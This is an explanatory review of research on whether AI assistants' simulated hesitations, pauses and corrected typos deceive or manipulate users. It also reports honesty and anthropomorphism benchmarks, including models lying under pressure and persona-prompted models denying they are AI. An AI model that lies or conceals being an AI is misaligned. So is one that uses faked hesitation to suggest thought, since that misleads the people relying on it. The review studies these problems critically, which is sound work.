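A questionnaire about overall trust would not distinguish the two assistants. Travellers whose trust was perfectly calibrated would put the first assistant's chance of being right at 60 or 95 per cent, depending on whether it hesitated, and the second's at 88 per cent, which is also the first's average. An honest "um" helps travellers tell which answers are more likely to be right. An experiment that takes one rating at the end, such as the one by Jacka and colleagues, can show whether hesitation raised or lowered trust, but not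 whether it made trust more accurate.

For the assistant to hesitate at the right moments, it needs some measure of its own uncertainty. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether language models could match the way they phrased an answer to how confident they were in it. To estimate a model's confidence in a claim, they had it answer the same question 20 more times and checked how often the new answers supported the claim. Another model rated how decisively the original answer stated it. They then calculated

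faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

with all three on a scale from 0 to 1. If the new answers support a claim only 60 per cent of the time but the model states it flatly, the score is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. A model that sounded 60 per cent sure would score 1.

Without special instructions, models mostly stated everything decisively and scored about 0.5 or lower. Liu and colleagues tried many prompts, including one that let the models use filler words to signal uncertainty. Compared with a basic request to express uncertainty, this prompt raised the average score of each of the five models they tested. GPT-4o-Mini rose from 0.57 to 0.65, but the larger of two Llama models rose only from 0.56 to 0.58. Several prompts without fillers worked about as well. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

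The experiment used text, and nobody listened to the fillers or decided whether to rely on the answers. Faithfulness also differs from accuracy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as fully confident and would get a perfect score for stating the mistake without an "um". Liu and colleagues found only a weak to moderate relation between faithfulness and the usual measures of whether confidence matches accuracy. A rail company would therefore have to check how often its assistant's hesitant and fluent answers were right.

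Developers could also have the assistant state its uncertainty in words. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026), a paper on conversational navigation systems, proposes that a system choose stronger or weaker verbal hedges according to its confidence. It also cautions that people may tire of repeated warnings, and that constant expressions of uncertainty may reduce trust in reliable answers. One argument for "um" is that it is less tiresome than a sentence of warning. But a caller who hears "I'm not certain about the platform" knows what to check, whereas "um" could mean that the assistant is unsure, that the connection is slow or that the developer wanted the assistant to sound friendly.

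Google Duplex's "uh"s were an ambiguous sign of uncertainty, since only some of them accompanied a poorer guess. Many current assistants also pause to look something up, and an answer from a live timetable is probably more reliable than one the model gives instantly from memory. If the assistant fills that pause with "um", a caller who interprets it as she would a person's hesitation will trust the checked answer less than the unchecked one.

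## Whether hesitation sounds sincere

A caller who doubts an answer that begins with "um" may suspect that the speaker doesn't know, which is a doubt about competence, or is hiding something, which is a doubt about sincerity. Suppose a man looking for a used car asks two sellers whether their cars have been in an accident. The first, who bought her car a year ago, says, "Um... not while I've had it." She is honest but knows little about the car's history. The second, a dealer who replaced his car's crushed door himself, says "Never" without a pause. He knows about the accident and is lying. If the buyer went by fluency alone, he would believe the dealer over the honest seller.

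Listeners may not distinguish between a speaker who is lying and one who is unsure. *Here's what we listen for when deciding whether a speaker is lying* (Young, 2021) reports research in which people heard the same pattern of pitch, loudness and duration as a sign of either lying or uncertainty. A low trustworthiness rating after an "um" could therefore mean that listeners suspected either one. When Brennan and Williams had people answer general knowledge questions, listeners had little reason to suspect lies, so their doubts were presumably about competence.

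### Listeners who expect lies

Researchers can study sincerity separately by using a speaker who knows the answer and has a reason to lie. In *The truth about lying*, Loy, Rohde and Corley (2015) showed people two objects on a screen, one of which supposedly hid treasure. A recorded voice said where the treasure was, and listeners knew the speaker might sometimes lie. In the first experiment, 21 people heard either "The treasure is behind the frog" or the same sentence with "um" at the start. They looked more at the frog after the fluent version and more at the other object after the "um". The difference appeared 400 milliseconds after the word "frog" began, so they became suspicious almost as soon as they knew which object the speaker had named. Another 22 people heard the hesitation later in the sentence, as in "behind thee, uh, frog", with much the same result. The team published the full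 account in 2017.

Loy, Rohde and Corley (2018), in *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive*, then had 24 pairs of people play a similar game face to face. The speaker could see where the treasure was and was free to lie about it. The guesser scored by choosing the right object, and the speaker scored if the guesser chose the wrong one. In the 1,149 statements the researchers analysed, a pause, filled or silent, lowered the odds that the guesser would believe the speaker by about a third. But the odds that a statement was true were about 30 per cent higher when the speaker paused. The guessers were right 48 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

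The evidence about guessers is stronger than the evidence about speakers. The researchers compared 32 statistical models of when speakers lied, and eight fitted about equally well, including two that left out pauses. The rules of the game also complicate the result, because speakers scored only when the guesser chose wrongly, so even those telling the truth wanted to be disbelieved. A speaker who knows that people associate "um" with lying might say "um" to make a true statement sound false. The researchers excluded two further pairs whose speakers admitted to manipulating their speech, but other speakers may have done so without realising it.

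Pistono, De keersmaecker and Hartsuiker (2024), in *Deceptive deception*, dealt with this problem by adding rounds in which the speaker had to tell the truth and scored only if the listener believed it. Their 24 pairs of Dutch speakers produced 3,225 usable statements, divided fairly evenly between honest truths, bluffs (true statements meant to mislead) and lies. A program trained separately on each speaker was used to distinguish lies from honest truths by the number of "um"s, "uh"s, silent pauses, repetitions, repairs and drawn-out sounds. It was right 49.5 per cent of the time. Because the training was separate for each speaker, the result also counts against the idea that each person has their own giveaway among these disfluencies.

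The same program correctly predicted whether listeners believed a statement in 61.7 per cent of cases. Listeners believed 61 per cent of the statements, so a program that ignored disfluencies and always predicted belief would have been almost as accurate. Pistono and colleagues compared the program's accuracy with 50 per cent and do not mention correcting for this imbalance. They conclude that listeners wrongly treat disfluencies as signs of lying, but only repetitions were consistently linked with disbelief. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that disfluencies did not reveal lies than that listeners took them as signs of lying.

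The players in all these games knew that some statements would be lies. A customer asking about opening hours has no such warning and may take an "um" as a sign that the speaker is checking the answer.

### What liars do

Some studies have found that people say "um" less when they lie. In *Lies, Lies and More Lies*, Arciuli, Villar and Mallard (2009) interviewed 32 people about two social issues they felt strongly about. Each person gave a real opinion on one issue and a false one on the other. "Um" made up 2.28 per cent of the women's words when they were truthful and 1.61 per cent when they lied. For the men, the figures were 2.44 and 1.51 per cent. True answers averaged about 158 words and false ones 174, so the difference was roughly one "um" per answer, which a listener would hardly notice.

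The researchers also analysed phone calls that police recorded while investigating Scott Peterson, whom a jury later convicted of murdering his wife. By their figures, he said "um" about 40 times in 1,077 words that they could verify as true, and once in 883 words of lies. The difference is large, but it comes from one man. One of the true passages they quote is his admission to a girlfriend that he had been lying to her, so he may have said "um" because the confession was awkward.

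In *Um, I can tell you're lying*, Arciuli, Mallard and Villar (2010) report that "um" was rarer and shorter in laboratory lies, while "like" showed no significant difference. They suggest that "um" is part of effortless, authentic speech, which is partly missing when people lie. Their earlier paper also considers whether liars leave out "um" on purpose because they think it sounds uncertain. The shorter "um" slightly favours the first explanation, because deliberately shortening an "um" seems harder than leaving it out.

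Lies may also contain more hesitations when they are hard to tell. Loy and colleagues describe an experiment in which people hesitated more when they had to invent a reason for stealing a satellite television, but less when they told simple lies about someone's appearance. Gullberg, Johansson and Johansson (2025), in *Producing deceit*, found a similar pattern with 31 Swedish speakers, who watched short films of minor misdeeds and retold them, both truthfully and with the blame shifted from the culprit to a witness. The speakers averaged 24 filled pauses per false story and 26 per true one. Short lies had fewer filled pauses than true stories of similar length, but long lies had more. Perhaps people can control their hesitations for a few sentences but not while they keep a long invention consistent.

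The participants also wrote some of their stories, and they deleted less when they lied, an average of 197 characters compared with 249 when they told the truth. Readers who could watch a message being typed would be wrong to take frequent corrections as a sign of lying.

Reviews of many studies disagree on whether people hesitate more when they lie. According to Gullberg and colleagues, a 2003 review by DePaulo and colleagues of 116 reports found no difference in pausing or hesitation between lies and truths, although liars repeated words more. Loy and colleagues note that some other reviews found more filled pauses in lies. This mixed evidence gives a listener little reason to take an "um" as a sign of lying or of honesty.

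### Slow answers

People also distrust silence before an answer. *Slow Lies* (Ziano and Wang, 2020) reports 14 experiments with 7,565 participants. In one, 1,133 people heard recordings of someone saying they had liked a friend's cake or denying they had stolen money from work. The researchers used the same recording of each answer and varied the length of the silence before it. A one-second silence made no detectable difference. Two seconds lowered the average sincerity rating by 0.41 on a scale from 1 to 7, and five seconds lowered it by 0.83. Ten seconds lowered it no more than five did.

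In another experiment, people watched actors playing suspects in a police interview. Viewers judged the suspect guilty 40 per cent of the time when the suspect denied the theft immediately, and 73 per cent of the time when the same denial came after about five seconds.

The size of the effect depended on what the speaker said and how much thought the question required. The table gives average sincerity ratings from the police videos and two experiments with written scenes.

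| What the speaker said | Delay | Immediate answer | Delayed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied stealing money from work | About 5 seconds | 3.84 | 2.44 |
| Said a friend's cake was "really good" | 15 seconds | 6.01 | 4.84 |
| Said a friend's cake was "really bad" | 15 seconds | 6.21 | 5.78 |
| Denied stealing candy earlier that day | 10 seconds | 4.65 | 3.03 |
| Denied stealing candy ten years ago | 10 seconds | 4.07 | 3.61 |
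| Denied a murder ten years ago | 10 seconds | 4.48 | 3.65 |

Ziano and Wang argue that people take a delay to mean that the speaker is suppressing the truth or making something up. A friend who says the cake is bad has evidently not suppressed much, so a delay makes her seem only a little less sincere. Someone accused of taking candy ten years ago may need time to remember, and in that case the delay's effect on perceived sincerity was too small to be statistically significant. Someone accused of murder shouldn't need ten seconds to remember whether they did it, so the delay still made them seem less sincere.

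Telling people to ignore the speed of the answer reduced its effect but did not remove it. In a further experiment with the police videos, the gap in sincerity ratings between fast and slow denials fell from 1.62 to 0.98 points.

The belief that liars answer slowly has more support than the belief that they say "um". Ziano and Wang cite laboratory and field studies in which people took longer to answer when they lied. A five-second pause may therefore be some evidence of lying, but an innocent suspect can also pause because the question shocked him.

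These experiments tested silence from people, so they can only suggest how listeners would react to a machine. LiveKit recommends an "um" with a 300-millisecond pause, which is much shorter than the delays that did harm. A longer search could be more of a problem. If a customer asks an airline's voice assistant whether a fare is the cheapest available, and it takes five seconds to say "yes", she may think it is being evasive when it was comparing fares. She can suspect this only if she thinks the assistant has something to hide. If she blames the connection, the delay should matter less, as it did when people thought the speaker was trying to remember. An "um" might then do more harm than silence, since a slow connection would not produce one.

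### What the setting suggests

The same hesitation can lead listeners to opposite conclusions about the facts. In *Non-plural interpretations of some*, Li, Rohde and Corley (2025) had people listen to mock interviews in which a candidate described her qualifications by saying either "I've got some 'A's" or "I've got, uh, some 'A's", then click on the picture that showed how many they thought she had. The "uh" made them more likely to choose one A or none. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, speakers confessed to eating from a plate of snacks, and "I ate, uh, some Oreos" made people more likely to click on the empty plate.

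So listeners shifted their reading of "some" towards the answer that would embarrass the speaker, which was fewer in the interview and more in the confession. Judging by their mouse movements, they were slower to settle on no A grades than on one. They apparently found it easier to suspect the candidate of exaggerating a single A than of lying about having any.

A speaker may also pause to spare someone else embarrassment. In a 2015 study by Bonnefon and colleagues, described in the same paper, participants imagined asking Bob what a group of five thought of their idea. Bob replied, "Some people hated your idea." Participants who read that he had first stayed silent for a few seconds thought it more likely that everyone had hated it. They took Bob to be holding something back. A hesitation like his could make a speaker seem less frank but more considerate. However, participants rated only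 what Bob meant, so the study does not show whether they found him more considerate.

When someone pauses before accepting an invitation, people usually conclude that she is reluctant. Ziano and Wang cite research showing that English speakers tend to delay answers that might offend, and that listeners expect this. In Chen and Yao's experiments, people also tended to take a humanoid robot's hesitant replies as refusals, which is the most direct evidence here that people apply such social reasoning to a machine. But they could have taken a reply as a refusal and still thought it sincere, just as a listener can recognize a friend's hesitation as a polite no without thinking her insincere.

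Hesitation might make an apology or a condolence sound more sincere. If a colleague says, "I'm... um... I'm so sorry about your mother," the hesitation may suggest that she is moved or is looking for the right words, whereas a fluent sentence might sound rehearsed. Some findings on effort are consistent with this. Ziano and Wang cite one study in which people thought slower recommendations had taken more effort, and another in which people judged difficult decisions more favourably when the person had taken longer over them. For easy decisions, however, a delay made a worse impression.

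None of those experiments tested a condolence. Ziano and Wang deliberately avoided questions such as what someone is proud of, because a pause before answering could come from strong emotion as well as from effort. Where the hesitation falls probably matters too. If a man asks his brother, "Are you sorry?" and hears "Um... yes," he may suspect that his brother had to decide whether to apologise. If the brother says "Yes, I'm sorry I... um... I should have called," he seems to be working out how to say it.

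### Sympathy and apologies from a machine

The experiments with synthetic voices discussed earlier measured qualities such as how hesitant, confident, competent, dependable or humanlike a voice seemed, but not how sincere. A listener could find a voice competent and humanlike without finding its apology sincere. Researchers could test directly whether an "um" makes an AI sound more sincere by playing people the same apology, compliment or expression of sympathy with and without the "um", and asking how sincere each version sounded.

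Developers also can't assume that results for people would carry over to machines. A colleague's pause can suggest care because she seems to be working to find the words. A listener who knows that an assistant could have produced the sentence at once may find its "um" theatrical, whether or not she thinks it dishonest. But people in Chen and Yao's experiment treated a robot's hesitation much as they treated a person's, so some listeners might hear care in a machine's apology too.

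These experiments therefore don't directly support the popular claim that an "um" makes AI sound sincere. The closest evidence suggests that it could make the AI sound less sincere when the listener has a reason to be suspicious. If a customer asks a company's assistant whether the company sells her data, and it replies, "Um... no, we don't," the hesitation is more likely to worry her than reassure her.

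## When a simulated hesitation deceives

A machine's "um" can mislead someone even when every word around it is true. Suppose a woman rings her dentist, and an automated receptionist that already has the answer says, "Um... Thursday at three." She gets that appointment, but the "um" and the pause, which a developer added to a finished answer, may make her think, wrongly, that the receptionist was still looking for a free slot. Whether the developer deceived her depends on how we define deception and, on some definitions, on what the developer intended.

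### Deception, manipulation and mere imitation

A person can deceive someone without making a false statement, or any statement at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives as examples packing a bag as if for a holiday, making an exclamation, and telling the truth in a faked accent. The accent is much like the receptionist's "um" because the words are true but the listener gets a false impression of the speaker.

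Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. Many say that a person who causes a false belief by accident misleads others but does not deceive them. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count accidents as deception too. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) points out that animals and plants deceive, though most cannot form intentions, and proposes that human behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead.

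Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three main approaches, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason, as trickery, or as pressure. An "um" puts little pressure on anyone, so the first two matter more here. Laws that ban manipulation define it in their own ways.

| Term | Definition | Requires intent? |
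|---|---|---|
| Deception (traditional) | Intentionally giving someone a false belief that you know or believe to be false | Yes |
| Deception (Thomas Carson) | Intentionally giving someone a false belief that you do not believe to be true | Yes |
| Deception (Chisholm and Feehan) | Causing or allowing someone to gain or keep a false belief, or to lose or miss a true one | No |
| Deception (functional) | Behaving in a way that has the function of misleading | No |
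| Manipulation as hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Influencing people in a way they do not notice and could not easily notice | Not mentioned |
| Manipulation as trickery (Robert Noggle) | Trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them | Yes |
| Mere imitation | Reproducing the outward signs of something without giving anyone a false belief | No |

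Carson's version is useful for machines because a developer may have no opinion on whether a language model really thinks. If it doesn't, she could still deceive people by intentionally convincing them that it does. Noggle's definition of manipulation covers feelings as well as beliefs. An "um" that made a caller feel guilty about hanging up on a machine could manipulate him without changing his beliefs.

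According to the encyclopedia's entry on deception, to deceive someone usually means to cause them to hold a false belief, so an actor who stammers on stage is only imitating a stammer. Philosophers disagree about whether humanlike machines are more like the actor or like someone who fakes an accent to fool others. Coeckelbergh (2018) cites Robert and Linda Sparrow, who argued in 2006 that using robots as companions or carers is akin to deception because it depends on people mistaking the robots for something they are not.

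### The argument that the cue deceives

The case against simulated hesitations and corrected typos has five premises.

1. The cue signals that the speaker or writer is in a certain state, such as searching for a word.
2. The system is not in that state.
3. People form false beliefs because of the cue.
4. Those beliefs change what they do.
5. The designer gains from this or could have foreseen it.

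Chisholm and Feehan would say that a simulated hesitation deceives as soon as it causes a false belief. On the traditional definition, the designer must also have intended that belief; foreseeing it or gaining from it is not enough. The harm depends partly on whether the belief changes anyone's behaviour, but a designer who fools a caller has deceived her even if she does nothing as a result.

A simulated "um" can mislead listeners even when a real delay follows it. Clark and Fox Tree regard "um" as a word, and if it only signals a delay and reveals nothing about the speaker's mind, a machine that says "um" and then pauses has used it correctly. LiveKit's 300-millisecond pause after every "um" would make the signal accurate each time. But Dinkar and colleagues describe research suggesting that listeners also look for a plausible reason for the delay from the speaker's point of view, such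 as trouble finding a word. When a developer has added the pause, the reason a caller is likely to infer is false.

A system's "um" can signal a real delay. When an assistant needs time to look up a booking, a caller who takes its "um" to mean "wait a moment" is right. A language model prompted to say "um" often will do so whether its next word is easy or hard to choose, although one could argue that it is always searching for that word, since it produces text a piece at a time. An accurate "um" sounds the same as a false one, so a critic has to know how the system works to show that an "um" is false.

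People can know that a voice is synthetic and still not know why it paused, so a simulated hesitation can mislead them. A common defence compares these voices to fiction, which misleads nobody because a theatre audience knows that the stammering actor hasn't forgotten his lines. But the audience also knows which parts of the performance to disregard. The dentist's patient has to rely on the voice for the time of her appointment, and she has no sign that the "um" is a performance while "Thursday at three" is not.

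This reply shows that callers could form false beliefs, but there is less evidence that they do. In Chen and Yao's experiments, people took a robot's hesitant replies as refusals, but they may not have believed that the robot was reluctant. *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) cites research that people mostly treat computers as human automatically, without a considered belief that they are. If a caller waits patiently for a voice to "think" while knowing that it doesn't, she has no false belief, so nobody has deceived her. On Noggle's definition, the developer may still have manipulated her if the aim was to make her more patient than the situation deserved.

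The evidence that disfluencies change what people do is also weak. Stokes and colleagues found no detectable change in road-salting decisions when a synthetic voice paused and used vaguer wording. Bluvstein and colleagues report that corrected typos fairly consistently made people more willing to take an agent's recommendation. But these were stated intentions, and following a real recommendation might cost participants money.

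A designer can foresee a mistake without wanting it. A company that makes realistic silk flowers knows that some people will think they are real, but it may not be trying to fool anyone. Gaining from the "um"s isn't enough to show deception either, because companies also gain from a clear, pleasant voice. The case for deception is much stronger if the company gains *because* callers are mistaken. Suppose it finds that people hang up less often when they take the voice for a person, and it keeps the "um"s for that reason. The "um"s then serve to mislead callers, even if the engineer who wrote the prompt only wanted the voice to sound friendly. If the company would keep them even when every caller knew why they were there, it probably has some other purpose.

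### Six cases

An "um" during a real delay accurately signals that the speaker needs more time, although a caller who hasn't been told she is talking to a machine may think it is a person. Google Duplex is a less clear case because it sometimes said "uh" during delays that its engineers had added. The caller did have to wait, but she was wrong if she thought the system needed the time.

An "um" tied to real uncertainty is honest in effect because a caller who hears it is right to doubt the answer, even though the machine feels no doubt. This holds only if the model's answers are wrong more often when they come with an "um", not just more variable.

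The definitions differ most on an "um" that a model learned from recordings. Nobody put it there on purpose, so under the traditional definition nobody has deceived anyone. Chisholm and Feehan would call it deception if it caused a false belief. Under the functional definition, the answer can change over time. The "um" begins as a by-product, but if the developer discovers that it makes callers think they are talking to a person, and keeps it in the next version for that reason, it has acquired the function of misleading them. The developer can't claim to be unaware of the "um" for long, since anyone who calls the system can hear it.

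When the answer is ready before the "um", as it was at the dentist's, there is no delay to cover. The developer may still have an innocent purpose, such as giving the patient a moment to find a pen. But a hesitation can also be meant to suggest thought, like the "little thinking pauses" in OpenAI's sample persona for brainstorming. Those pauses are imitation if users chose the character and enjoy them as part of it, but they are deception, even on the strictest definition, if the developer wants users to believe that the machine is thinking during them and users do believe it.

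A corrected typo from a system with no keyboard is harder to defend. The program that sent "helo" hit no wrong key and had "*help" ready before the customer saw the mistake. The typo doesn't fill a silence or signal uncertainty, and it makes the message slightly harder to read. Its only apparent purpose is to make it look as though a person is typing and checking the messages. But if a chatbot gives the wrong date and then writes "sorry, the 14th", it is honestly correcting a real error.

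Telling callers that a voice is automated corrects one false belief but may leave others. The woman who rang her pharmacy knew the voice was automated, but she could still take "Um... yes, you can" to mean it was unsure about her tablets. To correct that belief, the pharmacy would have to tell her that the hesitations were added only for effect, and keeping them would then seem odd.

### Whether developers should use the cues

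Abercrombie and colleagues argue against humanlike features that serve no purpose. They consider Duplex's use of disfluencies excessive, and advise developers to avoid such features, whether added deliberately or learned from data. They accept that people will treat anything that talks as somewhat human, and judge each use by its context. They worry less about people shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner than about people trusting a system sold as "empathetic".

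They also compare humanlikeness to a portrait, in which no single brushstroke makes the face. On this view, it is hard to blame one "um" when a caller mistakes the voice for a person. But a developer can't excuse a voice that says "um", sighs and calls itself Laura by arguing that none of these features would fool anyone on its own.

Dinkar, who also worked on *Mirages*, and colleagues see a trade-off between sounding natural and being safe. They worry that a system that passes for a person may give inappropriate advice in a dangerous situation, such as when someone asks a medical question. But they think a filler could be desirable in the same situation if it made the system sound as uncertain as it should. They object mainly to using fillers where they give people too much confidence in the machine.

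Bluvstein and colleagues warn that their findings could tempt companies to pass bots off as people, and they want policymakers to set limits. Their answer is for companies to disclose that the agent is a chatbot. Because a corrected typo also made a known chatbot seem more human, they conclude that a company can be honest and still benefit. Such a company is honest about the agent's identity. But the correction may work by suggesting a mind that monitors itself, even to people who know they are talking to a chatbot. If so, the company benefits from a second false impression, which disclosure doesn't correct. The objection is weaker if people merely associate corrections with humans, as they might associate a deep voice with authority.

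Others defend natural speech because it is easier to use. Google's engineers wrote that disfluencies made conversations feel familiar, and Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge an argument from social robotics that some humanlikeness makes robots more intuitive. Ease of use is a good reason to fill a long silence, but a weaker one for filling it with "um" when "I'll check that order now" would do. When there is no silence to fill, defenders need to show that "um" helps in some other way, and Chen's experiment showed no overall benefit for memory.

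Simulated hesitation is easiest to defend when it is part of the task. The simulated pastor built by Chaudhury and colleagues stumbles over his words because nursing students have to learn to talk to distressed patients, who often speak that way. The students know he is not real. The researchers themselves judged that his fluent answers sounded detached, but they did not test whether students learned more from the halting ones.

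A defender could also compare the "um" to dressing up for a job interview, an example the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation uses to show how hard manipulation is to define. Interviewers learn little from a suit about what a candidate is like on an ordinary day, yet it seems odd to call wearing one manipulative. But interviewers know that candidates dress up, and can allow for it. A caller can allow for an "um" only if she knows that companies add them.

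### Sales and personal data

The best evidence that humanlike design changes what customers do comes from an American clothing retailer. For *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020) built a Facebook Messenger chatbot that bought used clothes from customers. It asked what they wanted to sell, made a cash offer and, if they accepted, collected the details for a shipping label.

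The researchers randomly gave each customer's chatbot none, some or all of three features. The first was "social presence", which combined a human name, casual language, read receipts and a typing indicator. The second was a delay before each message, as if someone were typing at 70 words a minute. The third was a joke just before the offer. None of these is a disfluency, although the delay and the typing indicator do suggest a person at a keyboard.

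Of the 323 customers, 27 completed a sale. The rate was about 3 per cent for the plain chatbot, 9 per cent with one feature, 8 per cent with two and 13 per cent with all three. In this analysis, only the version with all three was clearly better than the plain one. The plain group was so small that its 3 per cent was probably a single sale. A second experiment, with 546 people, is more convincing. Social presence alone raised the rate by about 5 percentage points, which was only just statistically significant.

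The plain chatbot also involved some pretence. At the point where other customers got a joke, it asked its customers to wait while it totalled their estimate, then paused for five seconds. A computer needs no noticeable time for this, since the offer was the number of items multiplied by about $3.50. Any benefit of the joke is therefore relative to an artificial wait.

The customers who sold their clothes don't seem to have done so because they thought the bot was a person. In a test, 54 people recruited online chatted with either the most humanlike version of the bot or a human assistant. They rated the bot 2.97 out of 6 for humanlikeness and the assistant 3.93. Schanke and colleagues think customers could quickly tell it was a machine. Another 52 people tended to like the bot more when it called itself "Customer Service Chatbot" than when it used a human name, though the difference fell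 short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The humanlike version also did not make customers less careful about money. Because the offers varied at random, the researchers could measure how much the price mattered. With all three features, an extra dollar per item raised the chance of a sale by about 15 percentage points, whereas with the plain bot a better offer made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that people judge a humanlike agent's offer for fairness, as they would a person's. If so, making an agent humanlike could make it harder for a company to exploit its customers with low offers.

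The results on personal data are more worrying. With the plain bot, 9.3 per cent of customers gave the size of the box they needed, 4.7 per cent gave their address and 2.3 per cent gave their name and phone number. With all three features, each figure was about 16 per cent, so hardly anyone who began giving details stopped when the questions became more personal. But the plain bot's percentages fit four, two and one people out of about 43, so a few customers could have changed the pattern. These customers also needed to give an address to get paid. A chatbot that asked for unnecessary details would be a better test of exploitation.

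These results don't justify conclusions about "um", or even about corrected typos, which had inconsistent effects on people's willingness to share personal details.

Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021) found in *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* that humanlike chatbots made angry customers less satisfied and less inclined to buy again, because the design raised their expectations too far. An "um" might have the same effect if it led a customer with a lost parcel to expect the chatbot to use discretion as a person would, but the research was about humanlike chatbots in general, not hesitations specifically.

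### Companionship and fraud

Companies that offer AI companions are largely selling the impression of a mind. Suppose a man tells a companion app about his divorce and it replies, "I... um... I'm so sorry." If he thinks the hesitation expresses feeling, he may confide more and keep paying. Abercrombie and colleagues cite evidence that people reveal more about themselves to a system that appears to do the same, even when its disclosures are "patently disingenuous". They also note that chronically lonely people may be more prone to see objects as human, so the users most likely to misread the "um" may also be the ones who depend most on the app. But this evidence, too, concerns humanlike behaviour in general, not hesitation specifically. The man may also treat the conversation as a kind of fiction, in which case the hesitation comforts him without deceiving him.

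Fraud is a clearer case of deception, because a scammer who adds "um" to a synthetic voice intends the victim to believe something false. Chaudhury and colleagues warn that speech like their pastor's could help with phishing and scams. In simulated scam calls by Bhatti and colleagues, some listeners took fillers as signs of a person, which shows why a scammer might use them, but those listeners did not have to decide whether to hand over money.

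An "um" may not make much difference to that decision. A victim loses her savings because she believes the caller is from her bank, and a human scammer can tell her that too. The "um" matters most if she would have hung up on a machine. Chaudhury and colleagues recommend clear disclaimers for synthetic speech, which would help an honest company's customers, but a scammer would leave them out.

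## How to test a system for deceptive use of these cues

Most existing tests of deception by AI systems check whether a model contradicts what it knows or denies being an AI. Saying "um" does neither, so a voice assistant could pass these tests and still mislead callers with its hesitations.

### Tests for lying

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made to get someone to accept it as true. To test a language model, they give it a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement, and record what it claims. They also ask it about the same fact in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They count a claim that differs from this belief as a lie, but not a false claim that the model believes.

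When Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025, most lied more than a third of the time. Newer models do much better. The top two models on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard have honesty scores of about 96 per cent. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of Anthropic's own results, gives 95.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores count every response that is not a lie, including evasive answers and cases where the model had no stable belief. According to Scale Labs, these two categories make up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of responses.

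Suppose a travel insurer's phone assistant has the price of a policy ready and says, "Um... forty pounds." The stated price matches the assistant's belief, so MASK would count the answer as honest. The "um" may make the caller think the assistant was still working out a quote, but it contains no claim that a judge could compare with a belief. MASK also excludes deception by withholding information.

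Some developers' versions of the test also exclude responses in which the model is obviously playing a role. With this exception, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90 per cent, up from 0.67 per cent for Grok 4.5. The exception seems fair when the user asked for a story. But if an insurer's prompt tells a model to play a receptionist who hesitates, the caller has not seen the prompt and may not know that the receptionist is a role.

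### Tests for humanlike behaviour

Other tests look for signs that a model is presenting itself as a person. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models prompts designed to bring out six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One was anthropomorphisation, in which a reply indicates that the chatbot is a person or anything else other than a chatbot. AI annotators found it in 35 per cent of replies on average, ranging from 1 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76 per cent for Mixtral 8x7B. None of the models is newer than 2024, and because the prompts invited the behaviour, the figures don't show how common it is in ordinary use. An annotator might count a typed "um" as a sign of a person, but the results would not distinguish it from an outright claim to be human.

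*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured how often four models from 2024 showed 14 behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or a body. An AI playing the user held 960 five-turn conversations with each model. For nine of the behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a test with one question and one answer would have missed them. The researchers deliberately left out cues of voice and style, which include hesitations.

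They did check that the behaviours affect people, which a test of hesitations would also need to do. They had 1,101 people chat with a Gemini model prompted to show the behaviours either often or rarely. On average, people rated the first version 4 out of 5 for humanlikeness and the second 3.25. In short written descriptions of the chatbot, those who had used the first version were also more likely to write about it as they would about a person. But the versions differed in many behaviours at once, so the experiment doesn't show which ones mattered.

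### Tests of whether a system admits to being an AI

A caller who suspects she is talking to a machine can ask if it is an AI. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) put 20 versions of this question to six models in *Disclosure By Design*. When the prompt only told them to be a helpful assistant, most models nearly always said they were AIs. Giving a model a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, cut the rate of disclosure to below half in most cases. When the prompt also told the model not to say it was an AI, the rate in text conversations fell below 1.5 per cent for every model.

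*RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, used questions from 784 people who had imagined being unsure what they were talking to. Only 31 per cent of their responses were direct questions about whether it was an AI. Others were personal questions, such as "Are you married?", or requests for a video call, and many made no attempt to find out. Even when asked directly, the 17 text models disclosed that they were AIs between 8 and 92 per cent of the time, and the six speech models between 10 and 57 per cent. In text, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.1 disclosed 86 per cent of the time and the older GPT-4o only 13 per cent. In speech, the wording and sound of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model.

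Tests that ask a model whether it is an AI matter for hesitations because a persona that says "um" may also make the model less likely to say that it is one. But these tests measure only the answer to that question. A model that replies "Um... yeah, I'm an AI" passes, even if the "um" serves only to make it seem thoughtful. The tests also miss callers who have no reason to ask because the "um"s have convinced them that they are talking to a person.

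### What a transcript leaves out

The speech part of *RealityTest* used recordings of people asking questions aloud, hesitations included, but the AI that graded the models' answers read them as text. This is adequate for detecting the statement "I'm an AI", but it would not work for detecting hesitations in the answers, because speech-to-text software often removes them.

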